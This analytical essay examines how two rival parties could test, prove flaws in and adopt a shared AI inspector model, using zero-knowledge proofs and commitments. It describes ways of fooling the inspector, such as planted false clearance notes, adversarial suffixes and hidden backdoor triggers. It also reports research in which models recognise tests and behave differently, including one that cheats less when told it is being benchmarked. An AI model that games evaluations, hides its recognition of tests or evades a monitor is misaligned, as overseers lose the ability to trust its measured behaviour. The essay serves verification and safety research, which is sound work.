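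Cooperation has been patchy since the tests. Shortly after them, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, claiming that OpenAI had broken a ban on using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported talks on a binding agreement. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the report, the agreement would have covered commercial models but not unreleased ones, and neither company would have kept the other's data. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that negotiations were continuing, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test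 Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage.

Bowman and colleagues expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use might work better at scale. A and B could similarly share their routine tests and keep only their best attacks for the deposits.

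### Repairs restart the tests

Once the sides have shared their lists, engineers can start repairing the 29 known flaws. An AI model normally goes through testing, repair and further testing before release, Patricia Paskov of AVERI told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). After the 2025 exercise, Anthropic tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and reported significant progress on misuse. OpenAI reported improvements in GPT-5. Each company judged its own repairs. A and B would not accept that from each other. Each retraining requires a new acceptance test, so the engineers should repair all 29 flaws in one round. The estimate of 50 flaws applies only to the version before these repairs.

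Retraining may fix only the examples the engineers were given. To check, B could write 100 violating records for each miss, hand over 20 and keep 80. If the retrained inspector catches all 20 but misses 30 of the 80, the flaw is still there.

A side that has hidden a miss will worry that broad retraining might accidentally remove it, and may push for narrow patches instead. A can't take this as evidence of cheating, because narrow patches are often good engineering.

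The comparison is also less reliable in the second round, because each side has read the other's list and its testers will try the other's tricks. Suppose A finds 10 flaws in the repaired inspector and B finds 8, of which 5 are the same. The estimated total is 16, which leaves only 3 unfound, compared with 21 in the first round. Some of that improvement may be real, but some may come from both teams looking in the same places. The sides could use new testers who haven't seen the lists. This is easy with AI agents, which they can restart without any memory of the first round. It is harder with people, because a side with only a few good testers would have to keep some of them out of the first round.

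## Proving a flaw without revealing how it was found

If B refuses the inspector and gives no reason, A can't tell whether B found a serious flaw or simply lost interest in the agreement. If B explains fully, A gets the record that fooled the inspector and perhaps B's method of making more. B would like to convince A that the flaw is real and keep everything else to itself. The simplest claim it could try to prove is:

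"I know a case x that the fingerprinted inspector passes and the agreed checker calls a violation."

The fingerprint ties the claim to the version both sides are testing, and the agreed checker stops B from relying on its own reading of the rules. "Passes" must also have the same definition as in the acceptance test, for example three clean verdicts out of five runs.

### Hiding the case and hiding the method

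B may want to hide x, the method that produced x, or both. Sometimes x reveals the method. If x is a violating log with one added line claiming that joint inspectors had already cleared the run, anybody who reads x can use the same trick. If x ends in a string of gibberish that B computed from the inspector's weights, A can copy the string but doesn't learn how to compute others. If B's AI agents reworded a log 40,000 times until one version got through, x may reveal very little about the search. B might then hand over x and hide only its tools, unless x resembles one of A's secret training runs, which would suggest that B has a spy.

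A single missed violation is weak evidence, however, because even a useful inspector will miss some. If the inspector ordinarily misses 5% of violations, B will find a suitable x after about 20 attempts. To justify a refusal, B has to show that it can cause misses at will. The illustrative list of disqualifying flaws defined this as a method that hides nine out of ten violations of one rule. B is therefore usually claiming to have a method for causing misses, which is the thing it most wants to hide.

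### Commit now, reveal later

B can deposit a hash commitment to its finding, as it would when the sides compare lists. After the engineers repair the inspector, B opens the commitment and A confirms that B knew of the flaw on the date it claimed.

Anthropic does something similar with the software vulnerabilities that its AI models find. It keeps a public ledger of hash commitments and publishes the details of each vulnerability after its disclosure window has ended. To its knowledge, developers had patched 629 of the vulnerabilities it had disclosed. Outsiders have some reason to trust the entries whose details are still secret, because they can check the ones Anthropic has already revealed.

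B has no such track record with A. Its commitment proves that it had made a claim by a certain date, but not that the claim is true, since B can hash any text. B could also deposit fifty guesses and open only the one that turned out to be right, so the sides should limit the number of deposits and require each side to open all of them by a fixed date. If A later reports the same flaw, B can still use its commitment to show that it didn't copy A's finding.

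### A supervised demonstration

B can convince A sooner by using its method on violations that it didn't choose. Suppose the inspector misses 5% of ordinary violations. A neutral party draws 20 violations at random, and B has to make the inspector miss at least ten. The chance of doing this by luck is

Σ (from k = 10 to 20) C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 90 million.

A must not see the altered records, because they may give away the method. The demonstration could run like this:

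1. A writes 1,000 violations of the rule, and the agreed checker confirms them.
2. B puts its method into a program and loads the program onto a sealed machine that both sides guard. B can't change it afterwards.
3. The neutral party draws 20 of the 1,000 violations and loads them.
4. B's program alters them.
5. The agreed checker, running on the same machine, confirms that each altered record still breaks the rule.
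6. The inspector judges the altered records.
7. The machine releases one message, "at least ten missed" or "fewer than ten missed", and the guards wipe or destroy it.

A secure enclave could do some of the guards' work if both sides trusted the chip. The sides could also replace the neutral party with random numbers they generate together.

The odds assume that the inspector normally misses 5% of the kind of violation drawn. If it misses 30% of that kind, it will miss ten or more by chance about one time in 20. The machine should therefore run the inspector on the unaltered records too, and count only the violations it catches before B's program alters them.

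Ten misses out of 20 rule out luck, but they show with 95% confidence only that B's method hides about 30% or more of violations. B could show that the method hides at least 90% by hiding 29 out of 29, but a method that really hides 95% would manage that less than a quarter of the time. An honest B would therefore want a larger sample that allows for a few failures.

The checker is a harder problem because rulings on the duty to pause and test may take human judgement, and human judges would see and remember the altered records. B could avoid this by limiting its program to changes that can't affect the correct ruling, such as adding text to a comments field. The machine could then check that the program changed nothing else.

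### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, B needs neither a guarded room nor a neutral party. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh, 2026) describes a protocol between a prover and a verifier for a relation, which pairs a public statement with a private "witness" that makes the statement true. The protocol must have three properties. An honest prover always convinces the verifier (completeness), a cheating prover has a negligible chance of proving a false statement (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge).

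This small example uses remainders after division by 23, so 5⁶ = 15,625 becomes 8. B wants to prove that it knows which power of 5 gives 8 without revealing that the power is 6.

1. B picks a random number, say 3, and sends A the value 5³, which is 10.
2. A replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. B sends back 3 + 4 × 6 = 27.
4. A checks that 5²⁷ equals 10 × 8⁴. Both come to 20.

After the opening message, 10, is sent, someone who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to at most one challenge, because two correct answers would be enough to calculate the secret. A learns nothing from the answer, 27, because B's random number masks the secret, 6. A could have invented the whole conversation by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then working out an opening message to fit. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because with numbers this small anyone can find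 the secret by trying all the powers of 5.

Cryptographers can extend this to any calculation by turning it into a large set of equations. For a single case, B would prove the relation

R = { (h, c, k ; W, x, r) : hash(W) = h, commit(x, r) = c, inspector_W(x) = "no violation", checker_k(x) = "violation" }

A sees the values before the semicolon, namely the inspector's fingerprint h, the commitment c and the rule number k. Only B uses the rest to make the proof, namely the inspector's files W, the case x and the random number r inside the commitment. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a similar system for language models, in which a public fingerprint fixes the model while the input can stay private. B could also hide k and prove only that the inspector fails on one of the seven rules.

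B itself has to run the inspector to make this proof, so a side that can only query the inspector can't use this method. A should also check exactly what a proof system's designers guarantee. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined zkCNN, a proof system for image-recognition networks. zkCNN's designers define soundness for a single prediction but give no security definition for their proof of a model's overall accuracy, so it is unclear what that proof guarantees. B's claim about a success rate is closer to a claim about accuracy than to a claim about one prediction.

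### The cost for a large network

Proving a calculation takes much longer than doing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the slowdown at roughly 10 to 1,000 times in the published systems that report a comparison. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. In a test reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check.

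An inspector would probably be larger and read longer texts. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per weight per token, which is about 30 trillionths of a second for zkLLM and about 0.56 trillionths for FlashProve, a newer system on faster hardware. At those rates, one proof for an inspector with 400 billion weights and a record of 100,000 tokens would take two weeks with zkLLM and about six hours with FlashProve. The true times would be longer, because FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens and part of the work grows faster than the length of the text.

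*Beyond Training* (2026) says such proofs still need research and development, and that their overhead prevents their use with the largest models. That judgement concerns a commercial service that would attach a proof to every answer. B needs to prove a flaw only once, and could wait a week for the proof.

Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than time. zkLLM replaces some of the model's functions with approximations, so B might prove a miss that occurs only in the approximate version. Sable reproduces every rounding exactly but is not yet zero-knowledge, so it might reveal x. B needs a system that reproduces the rounding exactly and keeps x hidden, for the exact software that A and B fingerprinted.

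### Proving Heartbleed

Researchers have already used this method to prove that real software has bugs. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) begins with a dilemma like B's. If an analyst publishes a vulnerability, attackers can use it, but if the analyst tells only the software's maker, the maker may ignore it.

The tool Cheesecloth translates a program's public source code into instructions for a simple imaginary computer. The analyst privately supplies the exploit, an input that triggers the bug. Cheesecloth then produces equations that hold only if the computer ran the program correctly on that input and a built-in monitor detected a particular kind of error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data. The verifier learns that such an input exists and what kind of error it causes, but not the input itself.

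Cuéllar and colleagues proved that older versions of two graphics libraries, GRIT and FFmpeg, contained memory errors, and that OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, contained the Heartbleed bug. Heartbleed let outsiders read private data from a server's memory. Proving a leak took extra care, because ordinary leak detectors flag a program whenever private data might influence its output. They would flag one that reads a secret and then answers "true" whatever the secret is. Such a false alarm is acceptable in a warning to programmers, but a proof has to show that the program does leak.

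A could prove a leak in the inspector the same way. The private input would be two records that differ only in a secret and get different verdicts from the inspector, although the checker gives the same result for both.

The two graphics bugs and Heartbleed were already public, so the experiment tested the tool but not anyone's ability to keep a secret. A memory error is also easier to define than a broken rule. The proofs were interactive, with several rounds of messages between prover and verifier. That may suit rivals, because an interactive proof convinces the party that chose the challenges but not an outsider, who can't tell whether the two parties staged the exchange. B could convince A that a flaw exists without giving A evidence to publish.

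### What Google proved in March 2026

At the end of March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a new result it wanted to keep secret. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem like finding the 6 in the example above, but with 256-bit numbers and points on a curve instead of powers of 5. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problem with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has such a computer, but the fewer resources the attack needs, the sooner somebody might build one that can run it.

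*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, that could break a 256-bit key. One used about 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected quantum bits) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations. Another used about 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed around 200 million, and more than twice as many qubits.

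The team normally published its circuits but withheld these because attackers might use them. It still wanted cryptocurrency owners to know how urgent it was to change their encryption, and figures without evidence might have caused needless panic. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that the company had consulted the American government, and they urged other researchers to follow its example.

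Google proved that it had a circuit for one step of the attack, adding two points on Bitcoin's curve, but not that it could break a key. One version of the circuit uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. The full attack repeats this step 28 times, with about 197,000 extra gates for table lookups each time. That makes about 81 million gates for the first version and 64 million for the second, within the published totals.

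The proof also covered only a sample of the possible inputs. A checking program simulated the secret circuit on 9,024 of them, and the circuit had to get every one right. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of all inputs would pass with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors, so 99% accuracy was enough.

Google couldn't choose easy inputs, because the program generated them from a hash of the circuit, so changing the circuit changed the inputs. This technique, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, replaces the verifier's random challenges, so Google could publish one proof for everybody to check. The proof was then produced by SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly on an input that nobody else can see.

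B could make the same kind of claim about a method of hiding violations. It would commit to its program, use the hash of the commitment to select violations from an agreed collection, and prove that the inspector missed every one after the program had altered it. If A instead chose the violations at random after B had committed, 29 would be enough, because a method that hid only 90% of violations would pass about one time in 20. When the hash selects them, B could make trivial changes to its program until it got a lucky selection, which would take about 20 tries. Matching Google's 128-bit standard would then take 843 violations (0.9⁸⁴³ ≈ 2⁻¹²⁸). If each took six hours, the proof would take seven months on one machine or about two days on a hundred.

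### The forgery in April

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The claimed circuit had 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original verification code accepted the proof. Trail of Bits disclosed that it had forged the proof, but nothing in the proof itself distinguished it from a real scientific advance.

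The forger attacked the checking program, not the cryptography. The program read each operation's type as a number from 0 to 17, then used that number to find both the counter to increase and the operation to perform. To save time, the programmers had switched off a check that the number was in range. A carefully chosen larger number made the program perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit actually used nearly six million Toffoli gates.

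A second bug let the forger break the rules of quantum computing. A Toffoli gate flips its third bit if its first two bits are both 1. The program did not check that these were three different bits. If one bit fills all three places, the gate always resets it to 0, which erases information, and a quantum circuit can't do that. The forger could therefore build the circuit much as one would for an ordinary computer. The first working version needed 1,288 qubits, 113 too many to beat Google's smaller circuit, and the forger rearranged published methods to reach 1,164.

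Google fixed the program. The public record for its revised paper (Babbush and colleagues, 15 April) includes a note that the new version "patches software bug enabling exploit against ZKP soundness". The revised proofs use a new verification key, so the forgery no longer passes as one of them. Trail of Bits agreed that the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims, and thanked the team for its quick response.

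Google also changed the fingerprints of its circuits in the revision, although the circuits were the same. It had originally hashed the circuits as its program stored them in memory, but in the revision it hashed the files directly. People who trusted Google could accept that explanation. Between rivals, a fingerprint that changes during a dispute would look like a sign that someone had swapped the circuit, so A and B need to agree on exactly which bytes to hash.

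### Rediscovery by June

The secret lasted two months, until Schrottenloher (2026) published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* on 1 June. Its circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, who works at the French research institute Inria, released the code along with the design.

He took his main idea from a paper that Google's researchers had already published. Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google, explained the same day that the team had described a new multiplication technique in work on a different algorithm four months before announcing the proofs. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) wrote that the team "knew that all anyone had to do" was read the earlier papers and combine them.

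*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people, helped by AI agents, improved a public circuit step by step. The table gives the resources needed for one point addition.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | At most 1,175 | At most 2.7 million | Zero-knowledge proof, 9,024 inputs |
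| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | At most 1,425 | At most 2.1 million | Zero-knowledge proof, 9,024 inputs |
| Trail of Bits, April | 1,164 claimed | 0 claimed | Forged proof |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | About 2.4 million | Public code, 10,000 inputs |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | About 1.9 million | Public code, 10,000 inputs |
| Long and colleagues, July | 1,162 | About 1.7 million | Public code, 99.8% correct on 100,000 inputs |

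The comparison is approximate. The contest's best-scoring circuit was smaller still, but it solved a slightly easier problem, so the table lists a version adapted to the full attack. Long and colleagues warn that the groups also count resources differently. Google proved only upper limits on the resources its circuits need. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), which reports a later improvement, points out that outsiders therefore cannot compare a new circuit with Google's actual figures. B could likewise prove that its method hides at least 90% of violations when it really hides 99%.

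### Testing the proof system

A and B would have to attack the proof system before relying on it, just as they attack the inspector. A bug could let B prove a flaw that doesn't exist. The bug could be in the agreed checker, the program that runs it, the virtual machine underneath or the cryptography.

Bugs in the virtual machines are common. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, tested six leading machines and found 14 previously unknown bugs, which the developers have since fixed. An older bug came from one missing check. A virtual machine stored the number 4,095 as two parts, 255 and 15, and checked them by calculating 255 + 15 × 256, but it didn't check that the second part was at most 15. A cheat could replace the 15 with 31, and the machine would accept 8,191 in place of 4,095.

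Wen and colleagues call such forgeries "invisible by construction", because the verifier sees only a proof that looks valid. Their tool found 25 of 37 known bugs, compared with 5 for the best earlier tool, but it still missed about a third. The proof system contains neither side's secrets, so A and B can publish it and invite anyone to attack it. Trail of Bits says it could find the bugs only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and instructions.

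Babbush and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind they warn about could forge such a proof. That hardly matters in 2026, but if A and B want to rely on a proof for longer, they could choose a proof system that uses only hashes.

### Knowing that a flaw exists

Even from a perfect proof, A learns that there is something to find. Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly" and gives three reasons why he wouldn't use zero-knowledge proofs this way again. Announcing a secret attracts far more people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists can be half the work of finding it, and everyone learns from the proof whom to threaten for the answer.

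All of this applies to B. If B proves that the inspector missed a violation of rule 3, A can move its testers from the other six rules to that one. If that raises their chance of finding the flaw from 1% to 3% a day, their chance of finding it within 30 days rises from 26% to 60%. A's spies would also know that B's testing team has something worth stealing.

B can reveal less by hiding the rule number, though A would still know to keep looking. Even a careful statement reveals something. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that theirs disclosed two features of their circuits that they thought would surprise nobody.

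Rediscovery is less harmful to B than it was to Google. If B proves the flaw during the acceptance test, the sides won't adopt that version, so A gains nothing by fooling it. The danger is that the repaired version still has the flaw and A has learned to use it. If B proves a flaw in an inspector that is already running, A may be able to cheat as soon as its testers find the flaw, so B should ask for a suspension when it presents the proof.

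### Bluffs

B may claim to have found a flaw when it has found nothing, perhaps to delay adoption. Without a way to prove flaws, A can't tell this bluff from an honest refusal. Once proofs are easy to produce, B's failure to provide one is evidence that it is bluffing. Suppose A thinks that half of all unexplained refusals are bluffs, that an honest side could prove its flaw 80% of the time and that a bluffer never could. If B refuses and offers no proof, the chance that it is honest falls from 50% to about 17% (0.1 / 0.6).

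A shouldn't rely too heavily on this figure. If honest sides can prove only 20% of the flaws they find, because most concern rules that need human judgement, the chance falls only to 44%. B may also have found a real flaw but withhold proof because it would prompt A's testers to look for the flaw. The agreement could let either side refuse the inspector without proof, but require proof from a side that also wants a longer deadline, an extra round of repairs or some other concession.

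### Flaws that the finder planted

B can also prove that a real flaw exists when B planted it. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) describes how a model's owner can deliberately plant a backdoor and later give a zero-knowledge proof that they know it, as evidence that the model is theirs.

In the acceptance test, B could plant a trigger during joint training, claim to discover it three months later and prove to A that it works on nearly every violation. The proof would be sound, but it would hide the trigger, which is the best clue to who planted it. B would then have a valid reason to refuse the inspector, and other countries might assume that A was the saboteur.

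B could have refused the inspector anyway, so it mainly gains a respectable excuse and somebody to blame. The sides can remove the grounds for blame by agreeing that a proved flaw justifies refusal but is not evidence of sabotage. They can also require the finder to open its commitment eventually. If each side has hashed the training records it contributed, engineers could then search for the ones that trained the model to respond to the trigger. This search wouldn't catch a planter who had tampered with the weights or the random numbers.

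### Refusal without repair

A bare proof is enough for B to refuse the inspector, because under the agreed list B only has to show that a disqualifying flaw exists. But the proof barely helps the engineers fix the inspector. They learn that it misses some violations, but they can't retrain it on records they haven't seen. Trail of Bits makes the same point about ordinary software, where a zero-knowledge proof can show that a patch is urgent but can't replace eventually publishing the details. The usual practice for software is to disclose everything 30 days after a patch becomes available.

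The engineers could retrain the inspector more broadly and, after each attempt, ask B whether its method still works and to prove it if so. B would have an incentive to say that it does. A proof can show that the method still works but not that it has stopped working, so if B said that the flaw was gone, A would have to take its word.

B could instead put its failing records into a sealed machine that retrains the inspector without showing the records to anyone. A would have the weights from before and after, and might work out from the changes what B had found. But A would take the greater risk, because B would be choosing training examples that A can't read and could use them to plant a new trigger.

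## What a pass licenses

A side passes the inspector when its acceptance test ends with no disqualifying flaw reported. Once A and B have both passed it, their negotiators will be tempted to argue like this:

1. Each side searched hard for serious flaws.
2. If there were a serious flaw, the search would probably have found it.
3. A side that found one would have reported it.
4. The inspector will behave in use as it did in the tests.
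5. Nothing important will change afterwards.
6. So A and B should adopt the inspector.

A can confirm the first premise only for its own testers. It has their timesheets and computing bills, but it has to rely on B's account of how hard B's testers searched and which flaws they looked for.

### How much a clean test should reassure A

Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that the inspector has a flaw B could use to hide violations. A's test would catch such a flaw 80% of the time. It has no false positives, because the agreed checker confirms each finding. These probabilities, and any others in this section without a source, are invented.

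Out of 100 inspectors like this one, 20 would have the flaw. The test would catch 16 of them and pass the other 4, along with the 80 sound ones. So 4 of the 84 inspectors that pass are flawed, or about 5%. If the test would catch only 30% of flaws, it would pass 14 flawed inspectors and 80 sound ones, and the chance of a flaw would still be about 15%. In general,

odds of a flaw after a clean test = odds before × chance that the test misses it

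which in the first case is 1/4 × 0.2 = 1/20.

A therefore needs to know its test's catch rate. It could have some of its engineers plant flaws in practice inspectors and see how many its testers find. If they find 8 out of 10, the best guess is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A clean test leaves a 12% chance of a flaw if the rate is 44%, and less than 1% if it is 97%. B's flaws might also be cleverer than the ones A's engineers thought of.

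A single catch rate also doesn't show differences between kinds of flaw. Suppose A's 20% consists of a 15% chance of an ordinary blind spot and a 5% chance of a planted trigger, and the test catches 80% of blind spots but no triggers. This is realistic if A has only query access, because cryptographers have proved that some triggers are then undetectable. After a clean test, the chance of a blind spot is about 3% and the chance of a trigger is nearly 6%. The trigger made up a quarter of A's estimated risk before the test and makes up almost two-thirds after it. Another three months of the same testing would catch most of the remaining blind spots but still wouldn't detect a trigger.

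### What B's acceptance tells A

B may have accepted the inspector because it found a miss that it wants to keep for itself.

Suppose B would find the flaw 80% of the time if it were there. Suppose also that B accepts the inspector 95% of the time when it secretly knows of a flaw it can use, and 60% of the time otherwise, since states turn down agreements for many reasons. Of 1,000 such cases, 200 have the flaw. B finds it in 160 of them and accepts in 152. B misses it in the other 40 and accepts in 24, for a total of 176 acceptances. In the 800 cases without the flaw, B accepts 480 times. The flaw is therefore present in 176 of the 656 cases in which B accepts, or about 27%.

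So B's acceptance should make A slightly more worried about this flaw, not less. If A's own test was the strong one, which left a 5% chance of a flaw, B's acceptance raises it to about 7%. If A's test was the weak one, B's acceptance takes the chance from 15% back up to 20%, where A started. (This assumes that A and B miss flaws for unrelated reasons. If they use similar testers, B has probably missed whatever A missed, and its acceptance tells A less.)

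The result depends heavily on how likely B would be to accept if there were no secret flaw. If B wants the agreement so badly that it would accept 95% of the time anyway, its acceptance is no evidence either way. A's diplomats may judge that likelihood better than its testers can.

The same acceptance is good evidence about flaws that hurt B. Suppose the inspector might leak B's secrets, and B would knowingly accept a leaky inspector only 10% of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, B's acceptance lowers the chance of such a leak from 20% to about 8%. This helps A a little, because some leaks, such as one through response times, would expose both sides. But each pass mainly reassures the side that ran the test.

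### Inspectors that notice tests

A's results also depend on the inspector treating A's fake records as it will treat B's real ones. AI models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and some behave differently when they notice a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real session, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. The researchers asked the models outright, so these scores are closer to an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted. Choosing a Chinese base model wouldn't avoid the problem.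 *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

How models use this knowledge is less clear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They found that during training meant only to improve capabilities, OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more and more about how their tasks were graded or overseen.

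Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticizes Anthropic for not saying how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

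*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in an earlier post, and calls the results very tentative.

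Models can also do worse when they notice a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study behind OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). OpenAI's researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in real sessions with its coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of the real ones. Their beliefs about the test's purpose mattered most. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour, succeeded 23% of the time. Six models is a small sample, and the real sessions only roughly matched the test.

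An inspector could easily make the same kind of wrong guess. Suppose A tests it with a record that shows a violation but includes a false note saying the joint inspectors have already cleared the run. If the inspector recognises the note as a trick, it will report the violation. But it might believe the same note in B's real records.

### Recognition that stays hidden

A cannot reliably catch this by reading the inspector's reasoning for signs of suspicion, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, and its predecessor Opus 4.5 did so 12.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5.

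Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model with 27 billion weights to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The model printed the sign on nearly every question from a standard exam-style benchmark. On one set of harmful requests, it printed the sign 5% of the time, but 94% when its instructions described the task as an evaluation. The researchers tried to predict the sign from the model's activations using ten simple detectors, 22 readings from a second technique, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. None worked reliably, even though this was in several respects an easy case.

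This gives A a second reason to worry. Someone who can train a model to print a section sign when it sees a test can probably train one to apply rule 3 strictly on tests and loosely otherwise. This hidden trigger would fire on everything except test records, so B would never have to put a secret phrase in its logs.

### How far this applies to an inspector

Most of this evidence comes from large, general-purpose models that chat or write code, and there are reasons to expect less trouble from an inspector. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models and found that those with two billion weights or fewer could hardly tell tests from real conversations. The best scored 0.714 on the same scale as above, compared with 0.819 for people. Some of the better ones were only recognising the format of benchmark questions. With format separated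 from purpose, the best score fell to 0.622 and several strong models dropped to about chance. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) also links reliance on format to smaller models. An inspector reads one kind of document, so its tests needn't look like exam questions. If A writes fake logs in exactly the format B uses, a small inspector may have little basis for telling them from real ones.

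The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is also mixed. Nayan and colleagues found that a model's ability to spot tests predicted little about its behaviour on most of their other measures. Telling a model that a harmful request was real lowered its compliance by about as much as telling it that a grader would assess the answer. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers.

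But the inspector may not be small. The reason for using an AI was that it could follow up on an oddity as a human auditor would, and the models that can do this are also good at noticing tests. OpenAI has said that stronger models more easily spot inconsistent details, synthetic data and contrived obstacles, and that a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. A's fake records are synthetic data with a planted violation, so a strong model may recognize them as a test.

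The error this causes could be large. Suppose the inspector misses 1% of violations in records it takes for tests and 10% in all others, and it takes 80% of A's fake records for tests but only 20% of B's real ones. A's test will measure a miss rate of 2.8%, when the rate on B's records is 8.2%. Running more fake records will make the measurement more precise but won't correct this gap. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict in 2026 for roughly this reason. The model it was assessing mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

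A and B can address this in ways that AI companies often can't. Each has years of genuine training logs, so A can edit a violation into its own real records instead of inventing whole logs. To measure how realistic the fakes are, the sides could also put A's fake innocent records and B's real ones into a sealed machine, train a program to tell them apart, and release only its score. If even the best possible program flags fakes no more than five percentage points more often than real records, then the inspector's false-alarm rates on the two can't differ by more than five points. That limit is too loose to support a claim of one false alarm in ten million, but it would rule out a large gap. The sides can't check misses this way, because nobody has a collection of B's real violations.

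With the weights, A could also change the inspector's activations so that it treats every record as real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with ordinary users. If the inspector's miss rate rises when A makes this adjustment, A's original figure was too low.

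The best check might be to keep testing after adoption. Before each inspection, A would load five fake violations into the sealed machine, which would mix them with B's records and report to A how many the inspector caught. With 26 inspections a year, A would get 130 tests under real conditions. If the inspector caught all of them, A could say with 95% confidence that the inspector's miss rate on such records was below about 2.3%. B might object to records it can't read, since one could contain instructions for the inspector. The machine should therefore judge each record separately and clear its memory in between.

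### What changes after adoption

The inspector's fingerprint stays the same, but the agents attacking it improve and the records it reads change. If A's test leaves a 5% chance that B has a way to fool the inspector, and B then has a 2% chance each month of finding one, the chance that B can fool it rises to about 16% after six months and 25% after a year. B's monthly chance would probably grow as its tools improved, so these figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

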